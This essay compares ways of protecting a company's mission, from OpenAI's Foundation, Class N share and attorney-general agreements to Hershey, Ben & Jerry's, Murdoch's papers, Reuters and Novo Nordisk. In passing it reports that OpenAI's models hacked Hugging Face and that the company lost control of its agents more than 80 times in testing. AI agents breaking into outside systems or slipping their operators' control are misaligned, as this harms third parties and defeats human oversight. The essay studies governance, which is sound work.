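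A funding deadline also strengthened the position of the attorneys general. SoftBank, which was leading an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, had said the total could fall to $20 billion if the company did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI was likely to win could therefore have cost it billions by continuing into 2026. This gave the attorneys general, who represent the public, leverage rather like that of the staff and investors who made exit threats in 2023.

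Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used chatbots. They said that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it (MLex, 2025). The following month they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 concessions. Jennings set out her conditions in a statement, while Bonta signed a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

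### The Class N share and the 26% stake

The Foundation holds Class N stock, the only stock with the right to appoint the company's directors, so its control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets, issue more Class N stock or, with narrow exceptions, give any other shares a vote in electing directors.

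The Foundation received a 26% stake in ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might need caution.

*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. The sale would free it from a financial interest in risky releases, but would also make its directors easier to remove, because shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the dismissal (66.7 ÷ 74). After a sale, two-thirds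 would be enough.

Other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Shareholders could still punish directors who put the mission first, and a director who expects to lose the job over an unpopular vote may hesitate to cast it.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board give the Class N stock away. OpenAI must give Attorney General Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control. The 21 days start only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires. But the attorney general has no veto, so the state would have to persuade a judge to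 stop the change.

### What the mission-only rule requires

In safety and security decisions, OpenAI's company directors cannot balance profit against the mission, as PBC directors usually can. The rule expressly forbids them and the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

The rule protects directors who want to be careful well. If they delay a model and lose a year's revenue, no shareholder can complain that they undervalued the revenue. The rule is much harder to use against directors who are not careful enough. Few boards would record that they released a model for the money, and OpenAI's directors could say that staying ahead of less careful competitors serves the mission. A judge would then have to decide what their real motive was.

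An enforcer also needs to know which decisions the rule covers. The contract that defines the SSC's approval right is not public, but the company must give it to Bonta's office.

| Condition | Who can act if OpenAI breaks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation; both attorneys general | The Foundation can give up its Class N stock |
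| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The Foundation, by replacing directors; both attorneys general; possibly shareholders | Directors' motives are hard to prove |
| The SSC can halt a release | The Foundation; both attorneys general | The committee may choose not to |
| The company supplies the staff and resources the Foundation needs | The Foundation, whose own judgment of its needs prevails; both attorneys general | The Foundation has to ask |
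| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | California's attorney general | The memorandum does not say how detailed the report must be |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | California's attorney general | Notice is not a veto |
| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles | California's attorney general | The Charter's promises are not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

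The last row matters because OpenAI promised in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with another careful project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Jennings's office called the Charter a key concession, but the memorandum only requires the company to publish it. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally.

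The Foundation is the first enforcer of most of these conditions, so an attorney general matters most when the Foundation's directors fail to act. In principle, the state could sue them for keeping company directors who undermine the mission, or for allowing a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The case would be hard to win if the Foundation's directors had given in to prevent a mass walkout, since they could argue that a company without staff would not have served the mission.

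The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no penalty for breaking it. The only parties are Bonta, on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI. They can end it by agreement at any time, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it without anyone else's consent.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the July incident in which the company's models hacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its cover: California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and misleading business practices, and public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community.

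Bonta could have used both grounds against a company with no nonprofit, because neither depends on the restructuring agreements or on OpenAI having a charitable mission.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. His office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), which said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

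OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. His first point has some merit, because other companies' models also broke into outside systems that year, but it does not address the accusation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

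Bonta may have had practical reasons for building the case on laws that apply to everyone, rather than on the special powers over OpenAI he had spent over a year negotiating. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, while the memorandum provides for no penalties. He can also prove that a public statement was misleading without showing what the directors had in mind or settling what "safety and security" covers. Enforcing the Foundation's duties might also have led to an argument over Delaware law.

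The complaint also raises doubts about how well the memorandum keeps Bonta's office informed. The memorandum entitles the office to meet OpenAI's senior managers at least quarterly and to receive "timely information" about the company's operations. Yet the office resorted to subpoenas after the incident, and the complaint says OpenAI answered them with little beyond published material and redacted messages. OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the complaint is accurate, the public's main enforcer had nearly as much trouble finding out what had happened as the SSC seems to have had.

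Others have taken a similar route. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they demanded that OpenAI keep its records and stop the tests in which models attempt advanced hacking. Four nonprofit groups sued in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. They cannot collect civil penalties, but they can ask a judge to order a company to change its conduct.

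These laws apply even to companies that never promised to put a mission first. But a board could give up its mission for money without breaking them, as long as it didn't deceive a customer or endanger anyone in a way that a court would call a nuisance.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, comes closer to enforcing a company's own promises, because it penalizes a developer that violates its published safety framework. But this gives developers a reason to promise less, as Not For Private Gain argues OpenAI has done.

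### Hershey, 2002

Attorneys general have intervened in a charity's control of a company before. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a trust that runs a school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust owned a little under a third of the Hershey company's shares, which carried about three-quarters of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock. In July the trustees announced that they wanted to sell, as most financial advisers would have recommended.

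People in the town feared that a buyer would close the factory. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was running for governor that year. He asked a county court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community, and won a preliminary injunction in early September. Two weeks later the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the sale. The state legislature then passed a law requiring trustees in that position to notify the attorney general before they sell control.

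Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated what this cost using an event study, which compares a share price's movement after news with the movement predicted from the wider market. News of the sale raised Hershey's share price by over 25% more than expected, from $62.50 to $78.30. The cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%, to $65. They concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's.

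The $2.7 billion is a debatable measure of harm to society. Share prices leave out the harm a closed factory would have done to the town, and a rival may pay a high price for a company partly because it expects less competition afterwards. The $850 million is harder to dismiss. Fisher used his power over a charity to protect people who were not its beneficiaries. The trust existed to educate needy children, and the $850 million could have paid for many more places at the school.

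Fisher and the two attorneys general in the OpenAI case all kept a charity in control of a company. Control had little to do with the mission at Hershey, since a school does not need to own a chocolate company. It is the main protection for OpenAI's mission, because a charity that only gave away money could not halt the release of a model. The cases are more alike in showing that an attorney general can stop or reshape a very large transaction, even one that the charity's own board wants.

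### Officials with motives of their own

The Hershey case is the standard warning against relying on elected officials, and part of that warning applies to OpenAI. California Attorney General Bonta's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, growth and tax revenue in the state, and its first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment among his achievements, next to safety. The commitment does nothing for the rest of humanity, and Bonta may have given something up to get it.

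OpenAI could also use California's interest in local jobs against the state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring ran into too much opposition. OpenAI said it had no such plans. But an attorney general who cares about local jobs can be pressured by a company's threat to leave, much as a board that wants to keep its staff can be pressured by their threat to quit. Delaware can be pressured in a similar way, because it earns a large share of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there.

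But local interests do not explain the most important concessions. California gains no jobs from a committee that can halt a release or from a rule that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions. The timing of the November lawsuit does not look like campaigning either, since Bonta sued two weeks after an election, whereas Fisher went to court two months before one. The Republicans who wrote to Altman in August also shared the concern of Bonta and Jennings, despite having no party loyalty to them, as both are Democrats.

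A more likely problem is that officials will enforce only what voters notice, and an overseer's slow loss of real authority gets little press coverage until something goes wrong. Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board after young people had died, and Bonta sued after a hack that made headlines worldwide. There is no public sign that either has sued over the SSC's apparent lack of staff, although a better-staffed committee might have prevented the hack.

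Attorneys general also act more slowly than a boardroom crisis unfolds. Jennings's review of the restructuring took just over a year, and Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face incident. In November 2023, OpenAI's board lost control in four days. A judge can't stop a staff revolt but can freeze a transaction while the lawyers argue, so an attorney general can move faster when a company needs to complete one, as Fisher did.

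Even with these faults, the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI are better placed to enforce a mission than anyone who oversees Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity, so state officials probably have much less power over its trustees. That leaves enforcement mostly to the company and its larger shareholders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has his own motives, but he does not make money when OpenAI releases a model.

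## Older mission protections that failed and that held

An overseer with enough votes can replace a company's directors without going to court, so it hardly needs an outside enforcer. Many founders have accepted weaker protection, selling all the votes to a buyer who promised by contract to leave certain decisions to an independent body. Companies outside AI have used both arrangements for decades, and some have been through serious fights over control.

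None of these companies had a safety mission. An ice cream maker wanted to campaign for social causes, newspapers and a news agency wanted editorial independence, and a Danish foundation wanted a drug company to last. Their histories are therefore poor evidence about whether an overseer would recognize a dangerous AI model or give up revenue to stop it, but better evidence about how an owner gets around a promise and how long that takes.

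Unlike OpenAI, these older companies held most of their value in brands, patents, archives and factories, which employees could not take with them. OpenAI's charity had the full right to choose the directors in 2023, and its board still lost to a threatened staff walkout. So votes can protect an overseer against other owners, but the older cases can't show that votes protect it against the company's own staff.

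### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

In April 2000, Unilever (2000) announced that the board of Ben & Jerry's had accepted its $326 million offer. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield had founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending. Unilever's lawyers designed an unusual structure to make its bid stand out, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the foundation and the independent directors in their case against Unilever. The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, as saying that the board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

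Unilever's US subsidiary, Conopco, got every share of Ben & Jerry's and therefore every vote. In return, it promised to vote as others directed. Of the 11 seats on Ben & Jerry's board, seven would go to independent directors who chose their own successors. An investment firm would fill two, Unilever would fill one, and the chief executive would hold the last. The merger agreement, which Cohen later filed in court as part of his *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), contains the main promises and their limits.

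| Promise | Limit on the promise | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilever elects the independent directors' chosen candidates | All directors must follow Unilever's code of conduct | Anyone on the board just before the breach, or a rejected candidate |
| Unilever removes an independent director only if most of the independent directors ask in writing | None | Anyone on the board just before the breach |
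| The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission | Unilever has the final say on the annual business plan | Ben & Jerry's |
| The board can block new products, marketing and uses of the trademark | Only if a majority reasonably finds them inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity | Ben & Jerry's |
| Unilever consults directors in good faith before it appoints or removes the chief executive | Unilever makes the decision | Ben & Jerry's |
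| Ben & Jerry's gives at least $1.1 million a year to charity | After ten years, only while Unilever finds the foundation's work reasonably acceptable | Ben & Jerry's |

The last column mattered most. Ben & Jerry's could enforce the promises about its mission, but Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and appointed its chief executive, so Unilever would in effect have had to sue itself.

The lawyers had considered enforcement. They let two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, sue over certain promises to employees, including a livable wage, and made Conopco pay their reasonable legal fees. They also agreed that a breach would do irreparable damage, which should have made it easier to get a court order. But they gave nobody outside the company a similar right to defend the social mission.

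### From the West Bank to the courts

The arrangement worked for about two decades. The directors say they prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept genetically modified ones out of the ice cream. These decisions probably cost Unilever some money, but they did not cause it trouble outside the ice cream business.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The decision upset some of Unilever's US investors, including the billionaire Nelson Peltz, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Peltz joined Unilever's board the following year. The directors say Unilever supported the decision at first. In 2022 Unilever sold the rights to the brand in Israel to the local licensee, who kept selling in the West Bank.

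Without the directors' consent, Unilever sold the part of the business that their decision covered, so it did not have to overrule them. The directors sued in July 2022 on behalf of themselves and Ben & Jerry's. In August a federal judge refused to freeze the sale because they had not shown irreparable harm, and the agreement's wording on irreparable harm did not help them.

The two sides settled in December 2022. The sale stood, but Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority and agreed that decisions affecting the social mission should have the board's approval. It also agreed to pay $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. An amendment committed it to paying a Palestinian farming business $2 million a year for at least ten years.

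This second contract did not end the conflict. The directors say that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it. The directors sued again in November 2024. In January 2025, they say, Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream division, stopped an Inauguration Day post because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

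Unilever also had a reasonable argument that the disputed statements fell outside the mission. Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation describe its mission as "progressive, nonpartisan", and Unilever's lawyers called the statements partisan. The directors replied that the company had challenged administrations of both parties for more than four decades. In 2018, when Unilever already owned it, the company had launched a flavor called Pecan Resist to oppose Trump's policies. The agreement gave the board primary responsibility for the mission but provided no quick way to settle what the mission included.

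### Replacing the chief executive and then the board

According to the directors' brief, ter Kulve told Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." Ter Kulve allegedly added that if the directors did not change, he would get rid of them or fire Stever. Stever's performance review criticized him for repeatedly giving in to the board.

In March 2025 Unilever told the directors it meant to replace Stever within days. The directors say Unilever had been considering this for months but gave them four days to respond, before they had appointed the committee it was supposed to consult. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. If the directors are right, Unilever broke its promise to consult them, but keeping that promise would only have delayed Stever's departure, because the final decision belonged to Unilever. His successor, Jochanan Senf,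 came from Unilever.

Unilever was also preparing to spin off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance would not change as a result. The spin-off took place on December 6, 2025. Mittal lost her seat between December 12 and 15, when Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for directors, which counted years already served, and a new code of conduct that they had to sign.

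By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, three of them because of the term limit, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum had also refused to seat Chris Miller as a new independent director, days after ter Kulve, by then its chief executive, called Miller's appointment "excellent news".

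The agreement allowed Unilever to remove an independent director only when a majority of the independent directors requested it. Magnum argued that it had changed the eligibility rules, so some directors no longer qualified, and that it had not removed anyone. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the directors described these events as a purge, while Unilever described them as a lawful application of governance rules. Magnum called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" in a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

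The foundation also lost its funding, after receiving more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. An audit begun in 2025 found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls (Alfred, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*). The foundation disputes those findings and says earlier audits raised no similar concerns (Reuters, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut*). It had to leave its offices by July 15, 2026, and plans to close at the end of the year unless a court helps it. The owner may well have been entitled to stop paying, because since 2010 the payments had depended on whether the owner found the foundation's work reasonably acceptable.

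### Why most of the lawsuit failed

On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors had argued that their authority was illusory without a right to sue, and the ruling leaves them little recourse if an owner ignores that authority.

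The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Two claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement, which the independent directors signed themselves, also survived in full. Their survival doesn't prove much, because Unilever and Magnum had agreed to let them proceed for now. Still, the directors did best with promises made to them directly, which is probably not a coincidence. If they win on the eligibility rules, they may get some seats back, but only after a year or more off the board.

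Meanwhile, Magnum has been building a new board. In August it named three independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen argued that the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they would give Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). The new directors may be independent-minded, but they know what happened to their predecessors.

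Fighting the Ben & Jerry's board does not seem to have hurt sales. Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025, and Cohen has been campaigning against Magnum. Yet the brand's sales grew by about 9% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Magnum figures reported in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). The factories kept making the ice cream that customers were buying. An AI developer that lost its founders and most of its board would probably be in much more trouble.

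### Was the contract at fault?

Magnum puts much of the blame on Mittal. In September 2026 it filed counterclaims accusing her of abusive and discriminatory behavior, of appointing friends to the board, and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called this character assassination in response to her support for Palestinian rights, and said Unilever executives had once denounced the same allegations as slander. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

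If the allegations are true, the agreement also had a serious flaw for the owner. Only the other independent directors could remove Mittal, and Magnum says some of them were her friends. The directors say Unilever should have shown them its evidence and let them vote. The agreement required this, but an owner who believed the allegations would not have expected a fair hearing.

Even so, the chair's bad behavior cannot explain everything. Unilever sold the Israeli rights over the board's objections in 2022, and the term limit applied to directors whom nobody had accused of anything. The Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that lawyers have since begun asking whether the structure "was ever built to last". It lasted more than 20 years, longer than most AI companies have existed, but seemingly because Unilever had no strong reason to break it. Its survival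 is therefore little evidence that a similar overseer would hold up in a crisis.

The contract also determined which side had to go to court. Magnum could change the rules over a few days in December and leave the directors to spend years challenging them. If the independent directors had held a special share with the right to elect seven directors, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, they could have re-elected themselves. Magnum would then have had to persuade a judge that they were ineligible. It might have won, but the directors would probably have kept their seats during the case.

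### Two editors who resigned

Newspaper owners have made similar promises to protect editors. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times of London in 1981, the British government approved the sale without a full competition inquiry in return for guarantees. Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss an editor without the approval of a majority of the papers' independent national directors, or tell editors what political line to take. Because these guarantees were conditions of the government's consent, breaking them could be a criminal offense, which made them stronger on paper than an ordinary contract.

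Murdoch made Harold Evans editor of The Times and asked him to resign about a year later, in March 1982. Evans could have refused and forced Murdoch to ask the independent directors for permission to dismiss him. He held out for about a week and then resigned. Legally this was not a dismissal, so the directors never had to vote on it. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), Evans accused Murdoch of breaking the guarantees, which Murdoch denied.

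The independent directors could protect Evans's job, but they could not make Murdoch, who set the newspaper's budget and wanted him gone, work with him. The paper was also losing money, and its staff were divided about Evans. An editor in that position might understandably give up a fight he could win.

Much the same thing happened at the Wall Street Journal. The Bancroft family controlled the paper's publisher, Dow Jones, through shares with extra votes. In 2007 the family agreed to sell the company to Murdoch's News Corporation for about $5 billion, on condition that a five-member special committee approve the hiring or firing of the paper's top editors. The family traded votes it held outright for a contract meant to protect the Journal's independence.

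Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the sale closed. He told the staff that the new owners should have an editor they had chosen. The committee learned of the resignation only after he had agreed to go. It complained publicly that the company should have involved it sooner, but it could not order him to stay. It then approved Murdoch's choice, Robert Thomson, the paper's publisher.

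Neither departure proves that Murdoch interfered with the news. Owners and editors fall out for many reasons, and Brauchli may have sincerely believed that a new owner deserved a new editor. But a veto over dismissals gives little protection if the owner can make an editor's job unpleasant and pay him well to leave. Unilever's account of Stever's departure fits the same pattern, since a chief executive who resigns voluntarily has technically not been removed.

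The guarantees at The Times lasted another four decades, until the British government released Murdoch's company from them in 2022. They may have done some good, since an owner who needs permission to fire an editor may hesitate, and nobody would hear about the firings he decided against.

### The Reuters founders' share

British newspapers owned the news agency Reuters for most of the 20th century, and in 1941 they set up a trust to keep it independent and free from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it kept some of this protection in the form of votes by giving a single "founders' share" to a separate company run by trustees.

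The founders' share had no fixed number of votes. If anyone tried to take control of Reuters, defined in the rules as holding 30% of the votes, the trustees could cast as many votes as they needed to win. Issuing more stock could not dilute that power. A second rule barred anyone from owning 15% or more of the company, so a hostile buyer would breach that limit long before the founders' share came into play.

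In 2007, the Canadian publisher Thomson proposed to merge with Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees could have stopped the merger, but they made an exception for Woodbridge. In return, Woodbridge promised to support the Reuters principles of independence and freedom from bias, which would now apply to all of Thomson Reuters. The trustees kept the founders' share in the new company. The merger closed in April 2008.

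One could call this a failure, because the ownership limit existed to stop any one owner from dominating Reuters, and the trustees gave it up the first time a large, friendly buyer asked. Much of what they received in return was a promise, and promises had done little to protect Evans or Brauchli.

But the trustees made this decision themselves. They thought Reuters would be stronger as part of a larger company, which was plausible, since its rival Bloomberg had been taking its customers for years. They could also bargain, because Thomson needed their consent before the deal could go ahead. Ben & Jerry's independent directors, by contrast, learned of the sale of the Israeli rights too late to stop it. If an overseer succeeds whenever its own informed judgment settles the outcome, the trustees probably succeeded, even though they approved the deal.

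It is harder to judge how much the founders' share protects the principles today. There is no public record of the trustees using its extra votes to defeat other shareholders. Woodbridge may respect the principles because of the share, or because a news agency that nobody trusts would lose customers. Outsiders can't tell which unless the trustees oppose Woodbridge over something important.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

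Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation is the clearest recent example of an overseer using its votes to win a dispute. It controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Through its holding company, the foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes, because its class of shares carries ten times as many votes as the shares the public can buy. The foundation exists to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support scientific and humanitarian causes.

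By 2025 the company's American rival Eli Lilly had overtaken it in the US market for weight-loss drugs, and the company's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The company announced in May that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and in September that it would cut about 9,000 jobs. The foundation also wanted to overhaul the board quickly, but the company's chair, Helge Lund, was willing only to add some new directors and wanted to keep most of the existing ones.

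They could not agree, and on October 21, 2025, the company announced that Lund and the six other independent directors, who made up most of the board, would step down. The foundation proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to replace Lund. Some outside investors objected to the foundation's chair also leading the company, but 24 days after the announcement, at a special meeting on November 14, the shareholders elected him and the foundation's other candidates.

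Lund and his colleagues could have stayed and fought, but they could not have outvoted the foundation. Everyone else put together had about 23% of the votes, so the foundation did not need to persuade anybody. If votes had followed ownership, the foundation would have had 28% and would have needed the support of about 31% of the other shares for a majority (22 ÷ 72). It would have had to explain itself to investors, and Lund could have argued back.

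The foundation's votes made the outcome certain. It also had advantages that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, which kept the damage small. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years, so he understood the business and could take charge of the board himself. The foundation was replacing directors rather than a popular founder. No rich partner had offered to hire the staff, and scientists who left could not have taken the company's patents or factories with them.

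The dispute was about how to rescue a business, and both sides wanted it to make more money. Nobody knows whether the foundation would have acted as firmly if its mission had required the company to give up a profitable drug. Novo Nordisk is therefore good evidence that votes let an overseer get its way, but very little evidence of what an overseer would do when that would cost the company money.

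### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

A few famous cases can mislead, so a larger sample is useful. Denmark is the best place to find one because it has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. By contrast, US tax law has generally barred private foundations from owning more than a fifth of a business since 1969.

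*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues, compared Danish companies owned by foundations with Danish companies with other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their shares longer than other owners did. Their companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and were more likely to survive.

Supporters of foundation ownership often cite research showing that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. At a constant rate, about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies would disappear each year, compared with about 5.6% of the others.

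Foundations may end up with companies that would have lasted anyway. A founder usually sets up a foundation late in life, to look after a business that has already done well. By then most weak companies have closed, and founders who want to cash out sell to someone else.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 15% of new companies are sturdy, with a 1% chance of closing each year, and the other 85% are fragile, with a 10% chance. About 11% of all new companies then last 40 years. Now suppose that founders give companies to foundations only after 30 years in business. About three-quarters of the companies that last that long are sturdy, so about 51% of them will last another 40 years. The foundations in this example have no effect on survival, but the gap between 51% and 11% is similar to the one in Denmark.

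Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. But they cannot easily measure how much a founder cared about the company's future, which may affect both who the founder chose as its owner and how the founder built the business. A convincing test would need something like a change in tax law that pushed some founders toward foundations for reasons unrelated to their companies.

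Survival is also an awkward measure of success. If a rival buys and absorbs a company, the company disappears from the records, even if its owners got a good price and its products carried on. Foundations seldom sell their companies, so those companies would last longer by this measure even if they were no better run.

Low turnover among managers is just as ambiguous. Foundations may be patient with managers through a bad year, or slow to remove poor ones. Profits help a little to decide which. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed companies. If foundations often protected bad managers, their companies would probably do worse. But analysts and outside shareholders also watch listed companies, and many foundation-owned companies have no such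 scrutiny.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, studied more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that they performed better when there was more "managerial distance", which is roughly how separate a foundation's board is from the people running its company. The distance may not be the cause, since better-run groups may also be more careful about separating their boards. Still, the result is not encouraging for the OpenAI Foundation, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Novo Nordisk's foundation also reduced its distance when its chair took over the company's board.

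### Owners whom nobody can remove

The main objection to giving an overseer votes is that the overseer may be wrong. A foundation with 77% of the votes will win whether its plan is good or bad, and the other shareholders can only complain or sell. If the Novo Nordisk Foundation made a costly mistake, it would bear about 28% of the loss and the other shareholders about 72%, whereas a conventional majority owner would bear more than half.

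Nobody owns the foundation. Danish authorities can step in if its directors break the law or ignore its charter, but not if they only show bad business judgment. Ordinary shareholders can replace a board that keeps failing, and a company that does badly enough will attract a buyer who replaces the board for them. When a foundation holds the votes outright, it blocks both remedies. Those votes also protect only against other shareholders. In 2002, for example, a state attorney general stopped the Hershey trust from selling a company it controlled.

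Defenders of foundations can reply that most owners make mistakes and that the Danish companies do not seem to have done badly on average, but an average is less reassuring when a single mistake could be very serious. An AI company's overseer might block a useful model for years because of a risk that proved imaginary. It might also become convinced that its company had to build a dangerous system before anyone else did, and then nobody could outvote it. Anthropic's lawyers had a similar worry when they gave shareholders a way to change the company's trust without the trustees' consent.

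Any such failsafe brings back some of the weakness of a contract, because whoever can remove a bad overseer can usually remove an inconvenient one. Unilever's agreement left removals to the independent directors themselves to avoid this, but Magnum found another way to get rid of them. Under the Danish system, a foundation will sometimes be wrong for a long time. For a maker of insulin or beer, the stability has probably been worth that risk. For an AI developer, it depends on whether people are more afraid of an overseer who gives in or of one who is badly mistaken and cannot be removed.

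## Designs meant to keep an overseer's authority in a crisis

Most reformers worry more that overseers will give in than that they will be badly mistaken, so they want overseers to have more power, better incentives or more resources. Skeptics doubt that any of this can work while the company depends on investors.

### Can a company bind itself?

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, an article on OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the law professor Tallarita (2023) wrote that someone could perhaps design a "waterproof" defense against the profit motive, but that nobody had done so yet (Board Agenda, 2023). Investors prefer companies with vague commitments, and rivals can hire away the staff of a company with strict ones. In a review for Jotwell, Matteo Gatti repeats the article's point that by hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its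 shareholders.

Tallarita warns about AI that nobody can control. Corporate law deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the final say over the company's assets, but that helps little if an asset no longer responds to its owner. Tallarita therefore wants governments to take over. Until they do, AI companies should choose directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks differently from the people building the technology.

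Tallarita (2024) added that insulating such directors from investors would not be enough, because someone has to hold the directors to the mission. No contract can specify in advance whom to appoint or when to dismiss a chief executive, so outsiders need both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. Elon Musk had the incentive, but his lawsuit did not change who controlled OpenAI.

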